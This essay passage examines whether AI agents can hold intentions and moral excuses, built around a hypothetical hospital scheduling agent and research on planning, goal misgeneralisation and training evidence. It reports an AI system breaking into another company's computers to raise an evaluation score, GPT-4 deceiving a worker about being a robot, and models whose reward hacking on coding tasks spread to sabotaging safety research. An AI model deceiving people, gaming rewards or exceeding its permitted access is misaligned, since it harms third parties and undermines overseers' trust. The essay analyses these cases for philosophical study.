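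Of the requirements for having intentions, stability is the one language models seem to meet least well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these systems have beliefs, desires and intentions. Slightly rewording a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, and a new session starts with no memory of earlier ones unless the surrounding software has saved some notes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie the changing behaviour. But almost anything a chatbot does could count as an attempt to please someone, so this suggestion doesn't help unless specific predictions can be drawn from it.

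To support an excuse, an intention has to last only as long as the act, which takes much less stability than a career plan. AI systems have a better record of this within a single session. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a large task into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests, and try again when something fails. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a harmful example. During a security evaluation in July 2026, an OpenAI system running without its usual safeguards broke into another company's computers to score higher. The campaign lasted four and a half days, and about 17,600 of the system's actions were recovered. This is persistence of a kind, but an agent's instruction usually stays in the text that the model processes at every step. The persistence may therefore come partly from the instruction, just as a forgetful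 person may keep to a plan partly because of a note on the fridge.

Control is the mark of intention that matters most for Sliwa, because she relies on it to infer a missing intention from a wrong. Philosophers sometimes use the term *directive* for a state that shapes what a system does. Ward (2026) argues that citing directive representations is justified when they help to explain how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions. Researchers look for such representations in a language model by examining its activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes as it processes a text.

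The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how one of the company's Claude models completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already represented possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the representation of the last word influenced the words leading up to it.

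*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model as planning if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or concept and also shapes the words before it so that they fit. The paper tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the models that planned, a representation of a coming word such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an" rather than "a" just before it. This ability grew with model size. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

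A model can also contain a plan, or something that looks like one, without using it. Researchers often look for plans with a *probe*, a small separate program trained to predict something from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can *patch* the model, which means replacing some activations with those from another run and seeing whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies both methods. In every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion, the activations at the line break were compatible with a plan, but the models kept relying on the last word of the previous line. This needn't contradict Hanna and Ameisen, since a model might plan its articles without planning its rhymes. But it does show that a successful probe alone is not enough to infer an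 intention.

Some systems also settle on means to a goal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep robots out. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its working that it should not reveal that it was one, and then deceived the worker. The testers had supplied the goal, but the model came up with the deception itself as a step towards it. Coding agents settle on means more methodically when they write a list of steps and follow it.

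Part of such a plan may exist inside the model before it appears in the text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that moved around a grid using GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. Using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time and the next seven 3.8% of the time. Random guessing among the four possible moves at each step would get five in a row right about 0.1% of the time. Activations from after the reasoning revealed more about the next move and less about distant ones.

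These figures are far above chance, but they are weak evidence of a plan. An agent crossing a grid often repeats its last move, so random guessing is easy to beat. Recovering several moves also required somewhat complex probes, which might compute the route themselves from a representation of where the goal is. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) concludes from its own probes that models have a "myopic planning horizon", meaning that their activations mostly support the next local step in a chain of reasoning, not the whole route. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) finds a limit on how many steps of hidden planning models can discover when training rewards them only for finding a complete path through a network of points. The limit doesn't seem to come from the models' design, because earlier researchers got similar models to plan many steps by including easier problems in the training.

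For a task that takes hours, most of an agent's plan is probably in the text it writes, which the model rereads at each step. I see no reason why this should stop the plan from counting as an intention, since people keep plans in diaries. But a diary entry is an intention only if it guides what its owner does, and the same applies to an agent's written plan.

The evidence is thinnest for the exclusion of incompatible options. Someone who intends to be in Leeds at noon will normally turn down lunch in London without weighing it up afresh. In the couplet experiment, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at once, so they look more like candidates under consideration than like a decision. A better test would give an agent a plan, let it take several steps, and then offer it something attractive that conflicts with the plan. An agent with an intention should notice the conflict and either decline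 the offer or revise the plan. An agent that accepts the offer and leaves the old plan on its list lacks this mark of intention.

### Doing the work of an intention

Whether a system that only partly meets these marks has intentions depends on what you think an intention is. On the *functional view*, any state that functions as an intention is one, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, use the philosopher Christian List's three conditions for minimal agency. The system must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both together. Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing AI systems meet these conditions, although they think that current systems plausibly lack consciousness.

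These three conditions are fairly easy to meet. Altehenger and Menges point out that toddlers and many animals meet them too, and that this leaves open whether blaming them makes sense. The conditions also don't require planning. A creature could meet all three while acting from moment to moment on whichever desire was strongest. A functionalist who wants to credit a machine with intentions, and not just desires, therefore has to show that it also has Bratman's marks of intention.

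Critics worry that the functionalist view attributes intentions too freely. The simple optimiser represents the bookings and changes them to reach a target, so the view may imply that it intends to shorten the waiting list. A functionalist can accept that it does, or "sort of" does, because what an intention is about matters more than whether the system has one. The optimiser represents nothing about patients, so any intention it has is about the list and is not an intention to protect a patient.

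Functionalists have some encouraging evidence on that point. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, researchers could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When they left every game that began in one particular way out of the training data, the model still played those games just as well, so it had not merely memorised them. Systems of this kind can evidently come to represent things that their training never spelled out. But an Othello board is simpler than a hospital, and a system can represent a counter's position without having a plan for it.

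### Being well explained by intentions

*Interpretationists*, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing these states is the best way to explain it. For example, we can conclude that a neighbour intends to catch the bus without examining her brain. Interpretationists therefore think that searching a system's activations for intentions is a mistake, or at least unnecessary.

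Goldstein and Levinstein answer an older doubt about whether chatbots can have intentions, which was that they only produced text. They argue that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, and they add that some models now operate robot arms. They also cite experiments in which chatbots played economic games. In one, a player proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects the split. ChatGPT running on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously been the player who accepts or rejects. This is easier to explain by saying that the system took account of the other player than by listing its outputs. Coding agents make the case stronger because they pursue longer plans, which can go wrong in more ways.

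Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether a trained system can have intentions. The user supplies the agent's goal, the agent often forgets everything afterwards, and its conduct reflects pre-training, later training, standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. If so, describing the agent as having a single set of desires may make it seem more unified than it is.

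A more awkward consequence of interpretationism is that there may be no answer to whether a system has an excuse. Suppose that everything a scheduling agent does and would do fits both the aim of serving patients and the aim of avoiding complaints. On the functional view, there may still be a fact about which aim is at work inside it. On a strict interpretationist view, there is no such fact. This seems tolerable if you want to predict the agent, but on Sliwa's account, an excuse can depend on whether someone kept an intention or dropped it half a second before acting. An interpretationist could settle many cases by appealing to how the agent would have behaved in slightly different circumstances, but not those where both aims fit that behavior too.

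### Consciousness and understanding

Others think all this evidence is irrelevant, because a real intention requires something that language models lack. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires agency that can bear commitments, and that such agency requires *intrinsic intentionality*, the philosophers' term for being about something in one's own right. A map is about a city only because people use it that way, whereas a thought about the city doesn't seem to need anyone else's interpretation. Keshet thinks language models are like the map, because they only turn inputs into probabilities for the next word, using patterns learned from data, and software then draws a word from those probabilities.

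The description of the mechanism is right, but it doesn't show that the system lacks intentions. A complete account of a person's neurons might also leave out her intentions without showing that she has none. In the couplet experiment, the software did draw each word at random according to its probability, but a representation of the ending had already changed the probabilities. If there was anything like a choice, it happened at that earlier step, not in the draw. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related reply to the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only repeat patterns. They argue that a system that learns to predict the next word in a physics textbook may do so by representing some physics.

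Keshet also requires that an agent attribute its actions to itself. Conradie holds that intention itself involves a similar requirement, because a person who intends something must believe that she will try to do it and be able to retrieve that belief without outside information. There is a little evidence that models can do something similar. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations and then asked it about its internal state. In some circumstances the model noticed the insertion and named the concept correctly. That ability is still some way from knowing what one is about to do, and further from being committed to doing it.

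Understanding is a more promising requirement. Nobody can intend to protect a patient by keeping her appointment without some understanding that cancelling it would delay her treatment. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) draws on computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation to argue that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations at all, and so cannot understand other minds. This argument has some force against a model that only receives text, but less against an agent that changes a line of code, runs the program, sees it fail and tries something else, because intervening and watching the result is a standard way of learning about causes. I think AI systems understand some things and not others, so someone has to check whether a system understands what matters in the case at hand.

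Consciousness is harder to check, but it isn't obvious that an intention requires it. Someone who intends to fly to Tokyo tomorrow still intends to while in a dreamless sleep. A defender of the demanding view could reply that she can at least be conscious, but would then need to explain why that capacity matters for having an intention, and not only for being a proper target of blame. Altehenger and Menges observe that many philosophers who think it inappropriate to blame machines still grant that machines are agents in a minimal sense.

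### Borrowed intentions

On the *derived view*, there are plenty of intentions behind an AI system's behaviour, but all of them belong to people. Hilbert gives the fullest recent version, in an article for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He uses "goal" for what a training formula encodes and "intention" for the human act of choosing that goal and standing behind it. He then finds human intentions at five layers:

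- Layer 0: investors and developers choose the objective function, the formula that scores the system during training.
- Layer 1: developers select the training data and refine the system's behaviour with feedback.
- Layer 2: the company that deploys the system chooses its purpose, its users, its standing instructions and its safeguards.
- Layer 3: users tell the system what to do.
- Layer 4: users and operators watch for harm and correct it, or fail to.

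On this account, nobody has to intend a particular output. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die chooses the range of numbers and how likely each one is, but not which number comes up. Similarly, developers choose the process that makes some outputs likelier than others. For Hilbert, their degree of responsibility depends on how specific their intentions were and on what they knew or should have known.

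His argument is a good reason not to let people avoid responsibility by blaming their machines, but it doesn't show that the machines have no intentions of their own. That would follow only if the objective people choose settled what the trained system aims at, and it doesn't, for two reasons. First, the objective may fail to capture what its designers wanted. In Hilbert's own example, the designers of a health-care program used past costs as a stand-in for medical need, so the program underserved sicker Black patients. Second, the system may fail to aim at what the objective rewards, since several aims can earn the same score in training. Developers train language models to predict the next word, but it would be odd to explain a cancelled appointment by saying that the scheduler was trying to predict text.

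Hilbert replies that unexpected goals result from human intentions interacting with the training environment. He thinks this link to human intentions would break only if a system rewrote its own objective and replaced every goal traceable to human input, which he says no existing system can do. But an adult's goals are also traceable to her parents, her teachers and the language they taught her, and she still has intentions. Hilbert's own comparison of developers to parents also counts against the derived view. Parents may be liable when their child does damage, but this is because they are responsible for someone who forms her own plans.

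The July break-in raises the same difficulty. Hilbert quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". The people running the evaluation chose the end, a high score, but not the means. Hilbert himself writes that the system concluded autonomously that breaking into another company was the fastest way to get that score. If anything intended the break-in, it was the system. Hilbert could reply that nothing intended it, and that the people are responsible because they should have foreseen something like it. That may be enough for a court, and he says his framework doesn't depend on settling what machines are. But the derived view would then explain who is responsible for the harm without settling whether the system intended it.

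There is a parallel dispute about language. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the idea that a chatbot's words get their meaning from the intentions of its designers. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, take seriously the idea that language models are like photocopiers, which pass on meaning without creating any. They show how even new sentences could inherit their meaning from human writing. But they think this idea is harder to defend when a model uses a new name for a new thing, because no human writer had used the name that way. The claim that a system's intentions are all borrowed faces a similar problem when the system uses means that nobody proposed.

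If the derived view were right, "It was trying to help the patient" would mean that the developers or the hospital were trying to help her. That might excuse them, but it couldn't excuse the scheduler.

### The model, the run or the character

Suppose something in the hospital's system did intend to keep the urgent appointment. The intention could belong to the model, meaning the weights, which may be serving thousands of hospitals at once. It could belong to one run, meaning the processing of one job from start to finish. Or it could belong to the character the system presents, such as the courteous assistant who signs the messages.

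The model is a poor candidate for a present-directed intention. Its weights are the same whether a run keeps an appointment or cancels it, so the weights alone can't distinguish the two. They are more like a person's standing dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly distinguish lasting beliefs represented in the weights from temporary ones represented in the activations. They also suggest that each session might be a separate agent. On that view, a session playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another session of the same model may be writing a sonnet. This accounts for much of the model's apparent instability, since two agents may want different things without either being fickle. Treating sessions as agents also fits Sliwa's account, which concerns the motivation behind a single act.

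It is harder to say whether the character a model plays can have intentions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model continuing a text can infer what sort of agent probably wrote it, including that agent's goals. These representations then influence what comes next much as a writer's own intentions would. A model in the middle of a crime story may well represent an intention to poison somebody, but it would be a mistake to charge the model with attempted murder. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) explores the idea that interacting with a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. On that view, the assistant would have good intentions only within the fiction, as Hamlet is indecisive only within the play.

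An AI system that plays a scheduler really does cancel appointments, whereas an actor who plays a murderer kills no one. Whatever we call the character, the system's representation of a careful scheduler functions as an intention if it controls what the system does to the calendar, but not if it controls only the tone of the messages. We can tell which by examining the run, because that is when the representation either guides the act or fails to.

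Even a single run of a model can be too small a unit to assign an intention to. Companies sometimes divide a long job among several runs, which pass notes to one another. One run might read that a case is urgent and mark the appointment to be kept, and another might cancel it while clearing the list, after the mark has gone missing. The good intention, if there was one, belonged to the first run, but the second cancelled the appointment. A human team can have the same problem, but its members can still remember what they meant to do, while a run that has ended can't.

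## What an intention to avoid wrongdoing would contain

Before looking for an avoidance intention in the hospital's scheduling agent, a judge has to know what the agent would be intending. "Avoid wrongdoing" could describe at least three plans, and a system might have any one of them without the others:

- **Do no wrong.** The agent intends to avoid wrongdoing under that description, whatever turns out to be wrong.
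- **Cancel no urgent case.** The agent intends not to do one particular thing, which is in fact wrong. It need not think of it as wrong.
- **Follow the rule.** The agent intends to comply with a requirement, such as a hospital policy against cancelling appointments marked "urgent".

On an ordinary day, all three plans leave the same appointments in the calendar. They can differ when a referral letter describes a suspected tumour but nobody has filled in the urgency field. An agent that only follows the rule may cancel that appointment, while one that intends to cancel no urgent case has a reason not to. If the hospital withdraws the policy, the rule-following agent no longer has a reason to keep urgent appointments. Only the intention to do no wrong would rule out freeing slots by falsely telling patients that their consultant had retired.

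### Is it a fetish to want to do no wrong?

Some philosophers distrust the broadest of these plans. Michael Smith called the desire to do what is right, simply because it is right, a fetish. In an older example of the same problem, from Michael Stocker, a friend visits you in hospital and, when you thank him, explains that he came because it was the right thing to do. You would probably feel that he had come for the wrong reason. On Smith's view, good people care directly about their friends, honesty and fairness, and someone who cares about these things only because they count as "right" cares about the wrong thing.

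The worry is most convincing when doing right is a person's only motive, and less so when she has other motives and avoiding wrong limits how she acts on them. Your friend could visit out of affection even if he would have stayed away had visiting meant abandoning a child in his care. People also need the general idea of wrongdoing when their particular concerns conflict or don't cover the situation. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own judgements about what is right or good as such. That seems plausible for a system that does many kinds of work, because nobody can list every particular wrong in advance.

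Sliwa doesn't take sides in *The Power of Excuses*, but she notes that people who share the worry will measure intentions against a different moral goal, such as respecting everyone's humanity. By her measure, though, an intention to do no wrong can't be morally adequate on its own, since even the Nazi informer could have had it. A judge who found this intention in an agent would still have to ask what the agent counted as wrong and how it tried to avoid it.

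"Cancel no urgent case" is much closer to a plan, and it is a good one if the agent judges urgency by the patient's condition as well as the label. It doesn't cover other wrongs, but that matters less than it may seem to, because an excuse is always for a particular wrong.

Following the rule is harder to assess. Sliwa lets us measure a plan against a goal that the planner never had, so an agent with no interest in patients might still have an adequate plan if the rule were good. But she denies an excuse to the cynical doctor, who picks the same treatment as the caring one. A natural explanation is that the cynical doctor's plan serves the patient only by luck, because she would have picked something else if the prices had been different. A rule-follower's plan serves patients for as long as the rule does. A clerk who relies on a carefully written triage rule probably has an excuse if it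 fails in a freak case, but she has none if she can see that it is failing the patient in front of her.

### A limit on other plans

Nothing counts as finishing an avoidance intention. An intention to book a scan ends when the booking goes through, but an intention to cancel no urgent case doesn't end, and most of the time it requires no action. It works as a standing limit on the agent's other plans. In Bratman's theory, what a person has already settled filters the options she considers later, and an avoidance policy is a permanent filter of this kind. In the hospital it would work roughly as follows:

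1. The agent has a standing policy of cancelling no urgent case.
2. The hospital tells it to shorten the waiting list, and it drafts a plan that frees the ten o'clock slot on Tuesday.
3. It checks who has that slot and finds an urgent case.
4. The policy becomes a present-directed intention to leave this appointment alone.
5. The agent looks for another way to shorten the list, or reports that it can't find one.

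Sliwa illustrates the fourth step with a resolution to wear only black, which becomes an intention to reach for the black shirt when getting dressed. People notice when they are getting dressed, but an agent can easily cancel an appointment without noticing whose it is. The policy is useless without the third step, so anyone who really intends not to cancel urgent cases must also intend to find out which cases are urgent, at least when there is some doubt.

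Semler (2025) sets a related requirement in *On Artificial Moral Agency*. To be responsive to moral reasons, a system must reliably detect morally relevant facts, whatever task it is doing. Semler imagines a chatbot that, when asked, correctly sorts broken promises under "moral" and left-handed handshakes under "conventional", but misses the same features when they come up in conversation. The chatbot has moral concepts but isn't sensitive to what they are about.

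A limit also differs from a goal. If an agent's goal were to minimise the number of urgent patients who lose their appointments, it might cancel one urgent appointment to save two others, or lock the human clerks out of the calendar. An agent with a limit doesn't cancel urgent appointments itself. It could satisfy the limit by doing nothing, so a limit makes sense only alongside a task.

### Three things that look similar

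Intending to avoid harm requires a plan, which a system can lack even if it doesn't intend harm and reliably avoids it. Semler describes a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around people because it steers around every object in its way. It doesn't distinguish a foot from a chair leg, so it has no plan specifically to avoid people.

An aversion is closer, but like a desire, it varies in strength and can be outweighed. Suppose a scheduler subtracts ten points for each urgent cancellation and adds one for each day cut from the average wait. It will cancel an urgent patient whenever doing so cuts the average wait by more than ten days. A person who intends not to cancel urgent patients can also change course, but she has to reconsider her policy or apply an exception to it, as a sensible policy might allow for an even sicker patient. A big enough gain elsewhere doesn't automatically override her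 intention. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since a very strong aversion will look like a limit in almost every case an investigator comes across.

A trained refusal is a tendency to decline certain requests. A model might refuse when asked directly to cancel a sick woman's treatment, but cancel the treatment as one of many steps in a task to tidy up the calendar. A refusal can express an intention to avoid wrongdoing only if whatever produces it also constrains the model's own plans.

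### When an excuse needs one

Like innocent Jones sweetening the tea, an agent that moves a routine check-up to an earlier day at the patient's request has a good enough plan without thinking about what to avoid. So lacking an explicit intention to avoid wrongdoing doesn't by itself make a wrong inexcusable.

An intention to avoid a particular danger, such as an intention to check a label, matters when the risk is evident. The careless Jones lacked that intention when he took a packet from the bathroom cupboard, though the risk was evident. To generalise from Sliwa's example, an adequate plan has to include such an intention when the agent has, or could easily get, information suggesting that the act may be a serious wrong.

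For a scheduling agent, the relevant information includes the text it has processed, the records it can open with its tools, and the nature of the job. Some patients on a hospital waiting list can't safely wait, so the risk of cancelling appointments in bulk is evident before the agent opens any records.

### Can a machine act for moral reasons?

It might seem that none of this could apply to a system that doesn't understand morality. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two influential arguments of this kind in a 2015 paper about autonomous weapons. They thought the arguments were a strong reason not to let such weapons make life-or-death decisions, though other considerations could outweigh it.

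Their first argument is that computers can only follow rules, and moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules. They draw on John McDowell, who held that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) replies that a machine-learning system can infer its own principles from a large set of examples, so nobody has to write the moral code down. This reply looks stronger now than it did then, because language models don't work from a list of moral instructions, though their judgement may have other faults.

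Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would apply even to a machine that always did what morality requires. As Madock (2024) recounts it in *Robot warfare*, they imagine a racist soldier who obeys all the rules of a just war but kills because he hates the enemy, and a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by killing. Most people would object to sending either of them to fight. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this is because neither soldier acts for the right reasons, and that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

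Several replies accept this description of the machine but deny that it settles whether to use one. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier of sound judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time, and questions whether we should prefer the soldier. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is better than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Madock imagines a war fought entirely by robots in an empty zone, where nobody dies. He argues that if such a war would be permissible, a lack of right reasons can't be what makes these weapons impermissible.

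These are good points about whether to deploy a machine, but they don't excuse the machine. On Sliwa's account, an excuse depends on what motivated the act, and a low error rate doesn't establish that. Madock does address motivation in a footnote, where he says that machines, strictly speaking, have reasons for their decisions, but not human-like ones.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that some systems trained by reinforcement learning act for reasons in a minimal sense, because they represent what would follow from each option and choose accordingly. Semler replies that even if a chatbot does this, its reasons aren't moral ones. ChatGPT avoided sexist remarks because people had ranked such remarks low in training, and if they had ranked them high, it would have made them. Semler compares ChatGPT to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking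 to him.

Semler was writing about chatbots of the GPT-4 generation, but the argument would be weak for any system because it infers what the system responds to now from what its trainers rewarded. Most people would also have had worse values if bigots had raised them, but it doesn't follow that well-raised people are decent only to please their parents. Semler anticipates the comparison with children and answers that children come to reflect critically on moral principles, which these chatbots couldn't do. If so, the relevant difference is critical reflection, and the role of human rankings in training doesn't settle whether a given system is capable of it.

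An agent can also act for a moral reason in more than one way. Semler wants a system to recognise moral reasons *as* moral reasons. An agent would need that ability to intend to do no wrong, but arguably not to intend not to cancel any urgent case. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Similarly, an agent might keep an appointment because cancelling it would damage the patient's health, without classifying that as a moral consideration. This could be enough to meet Sliwa's measure, since even the case of Jones's sugar meets it. But if Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right that machines do not act for reasons at all, then machines have no intentions to measure.

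### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how they want their models to behave, and they favour different contents.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It rejects training a model to care only about conforming to an outside authority. Such a model might refuse to help make a biological weapon because a document forbade it, without caring about the people the weapon would kill. This objection closely resembles the philosophers' complaint about following a rule. Anthropic also lists a few things Claude must never do, but it presents them as limits on Claude's own actions, not as outcomes to bring about.

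OpenAI gives instructions a larger role. Under the late-2025 editions of its Model Spec, a model should pursue only goals that come from its instructions, which OpenAI ranks by who gave them, within rules that OpenAI sets. The model shouldn't adopt other goals of its own, including enforcing morality. It can still intend to avoid wrongdoing, because it can refrain from wronging people without trying to stop others from doing so. OpenAI also wants models to limit the side effects of their actions, particularly those that are hard to reverse.

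If training had instilled what either Anthropic or OpenAI describes, the scheduler would have stopped at the urgent appointment, though perhaps for different reasons. Anthropic would want it to stop out of concern for the patient. OpenAI's approach would also let it stop because the hospital asked for a shorter list but presumably didn't want it shortened this way.

### The urgent label in version 2

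In version 2 of the hospital case, the agent read the label "urgent" and cancelled anyway, because cancelling shortened the list. The agent may well not have intended to harm the patient, since her decline did nothing to shorten the list. But the risk was written in the record, so an adequate plan had to include avoiding it.

Several different agents could fit this description. One might have treated "urgent" as just another field in a table. Another might have been averse to cancelling urgent cases but given more weight to a shorter list. A third might have followed every rule it had, but the hospital had never written one about cancellations. A fourth might have had a policy of protecting urgent patients without forming an intention to apply it to this appointment. None had a morally adequate present-directed intention when it cancelled, so on Sliwa's account none has the excuse that a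 good intention provides.

The verdict could change if the agent had cancelled for a different reason, even if the label, the cancellation and the harm to the patient were the same. Suppose it had compared the two records and wrongly judged that another patient needed the slot slightly more. Then it would resemble the emergency doctor who weighed the right facts badly, and it might have an excuse.

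## What training shows about a system's aims

Whether the agent in version 2 has an excuse depends on why it cancelled, and its training may offer evidence of the reason. If the developers rewarded the scheduling agent thousands of times for keeping urgent appointments, that might suggest it now aims to protect urgent patients, but the rewards alone may not establish that aim.

This inference is weak because a reward depends on what the agent does, not on why it does it. Suppose every urgent patient in training was labeled "urgent", a hospital rule protected everyone with that label, and an automatic grader deducted points for breaking the rule. An agent that aims to protect patients, one that aims to follow the rule, and one that only wants a high score from the grader would all keep these appointments and earn the same score, whatever people intended the reward to encourage.

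*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, in every variation the agent meets in training, the best ways of pursuing one goal are also the best ways of pursuing the other. An agent could train in such an environment forever and score perfectly without anyone learning which goal it had. The training record still rules some things out. For example, an agent that openly tried to cancel urgent appointments would have scored badly, and training would have changed it.

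### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The levels varied a great deal, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

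The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward matched what the researchers wanted, since they rewarded the agent only for collecting coins. The agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue something else. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

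It is harder to say whether the agent was instead trying to move right or to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which suggests that it was trying to move right. But the component of the trained system that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin, and the system may not have had a single aim.

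In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This wasn't obviously a mistake, because nothing in training settled whether the goal was yellow things or lines.

More varied training can remove this kind of ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent could later find it anywhere. In a different remedy, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, without being told its score there, and came to pursue the coin. Somebody first has to notice which two things always go together,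 which is easy with a coin and a wall. But the hospital's developers would have to realise that every urgent patient in their training data had a correctly completed label.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which of the possible aims an agent is likely to learn. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Some agents had one goal, such as a red cross, and others had two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Although training had never required the agents to choose between objects, each agent's choices fitted a single ranking fairly well. Rankings worked out from some pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the others.

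Shape generally mattered more than colour in the rankings, and preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even when the second goal was unrelated to them. Someone who knows only the most recent rewards may therefore miss much of what shaped the agent. These were small networks in toy mazes, and a language model has a far longer training history. But *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models. The correct answer was always option A in training, and the models learned to choose by position.

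### Three explanations of one record

We can calculate how much a record of good behaviour can establish. Suppose a judge thinks the hospital agent aims to protect patients, follow the rule or please the grader, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one third. When new evidence arrives, she multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

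The training record doesn't change her probabilities. If the record has a probability of 0.95 under each of the three hypotheses, she multiplies their probabilities by the same number, and after rescaling each is still one third. Another year of the same record would not change them either.

Now take the referral letter about a suspected tumour, with the urgency field left blank. No rule covers the case, and nothing suggests that anyone will grade the outcome. An agent that protects patients will very probably keep the appointment, though it might misread the letter. An agent that follows the rule might keep it out of general caution, and one that pleases the grader has little reason to. With made-up but reasonable numbers, the judge's probabilities change like this if the agent keeps the appointment:

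| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of keeping the appointment | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects patients | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Follows the rule | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Pleases the grader | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

She has learned more from one unusual case than from the entire training record. She would have learned even more if she had seen the agent cancel, because the probability that it protects patients would have fallen to about 0.06.

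Her conclusion also depends on her starting probabilities. A label is much easier to detect than a medical need, and the maze and coin experiments suggest that agents often learn whatever is easiest to learn. So she might have started with only 0.1 for protecting patients and 0.45 for each of the others. The kept appointment would then have raised protecting patients to just 0.33, still below following the rule at 0.5. Repeating the same case wouldn't help much, since an agent that kept the appointment because of some quirk in the letter's wording would probably do so again.

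### The same cheating, different lessons

The hospital example keeps the agent's behaviour in training fixed and varies its aim. Researchers at Anthropic came close to doing this in a real experiment on *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might make a program stop before tests can expose its errors.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that presented the cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The models still cheated, but their other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). MacDiarmid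 and colleagues suggest that models learn from their early training on text to associate cheating with being a bad character, and that the instruction breaks this association.

If that is right, a list of rewarded actions leaves out what those actions amounted to in context. Both sets of models earned rewards by cheating, but only those without permission to cheat came to misbehave widely. Similarly, a record that the hospital agent earned points for cancelling appointments would mean little without the instructions it had at the time.

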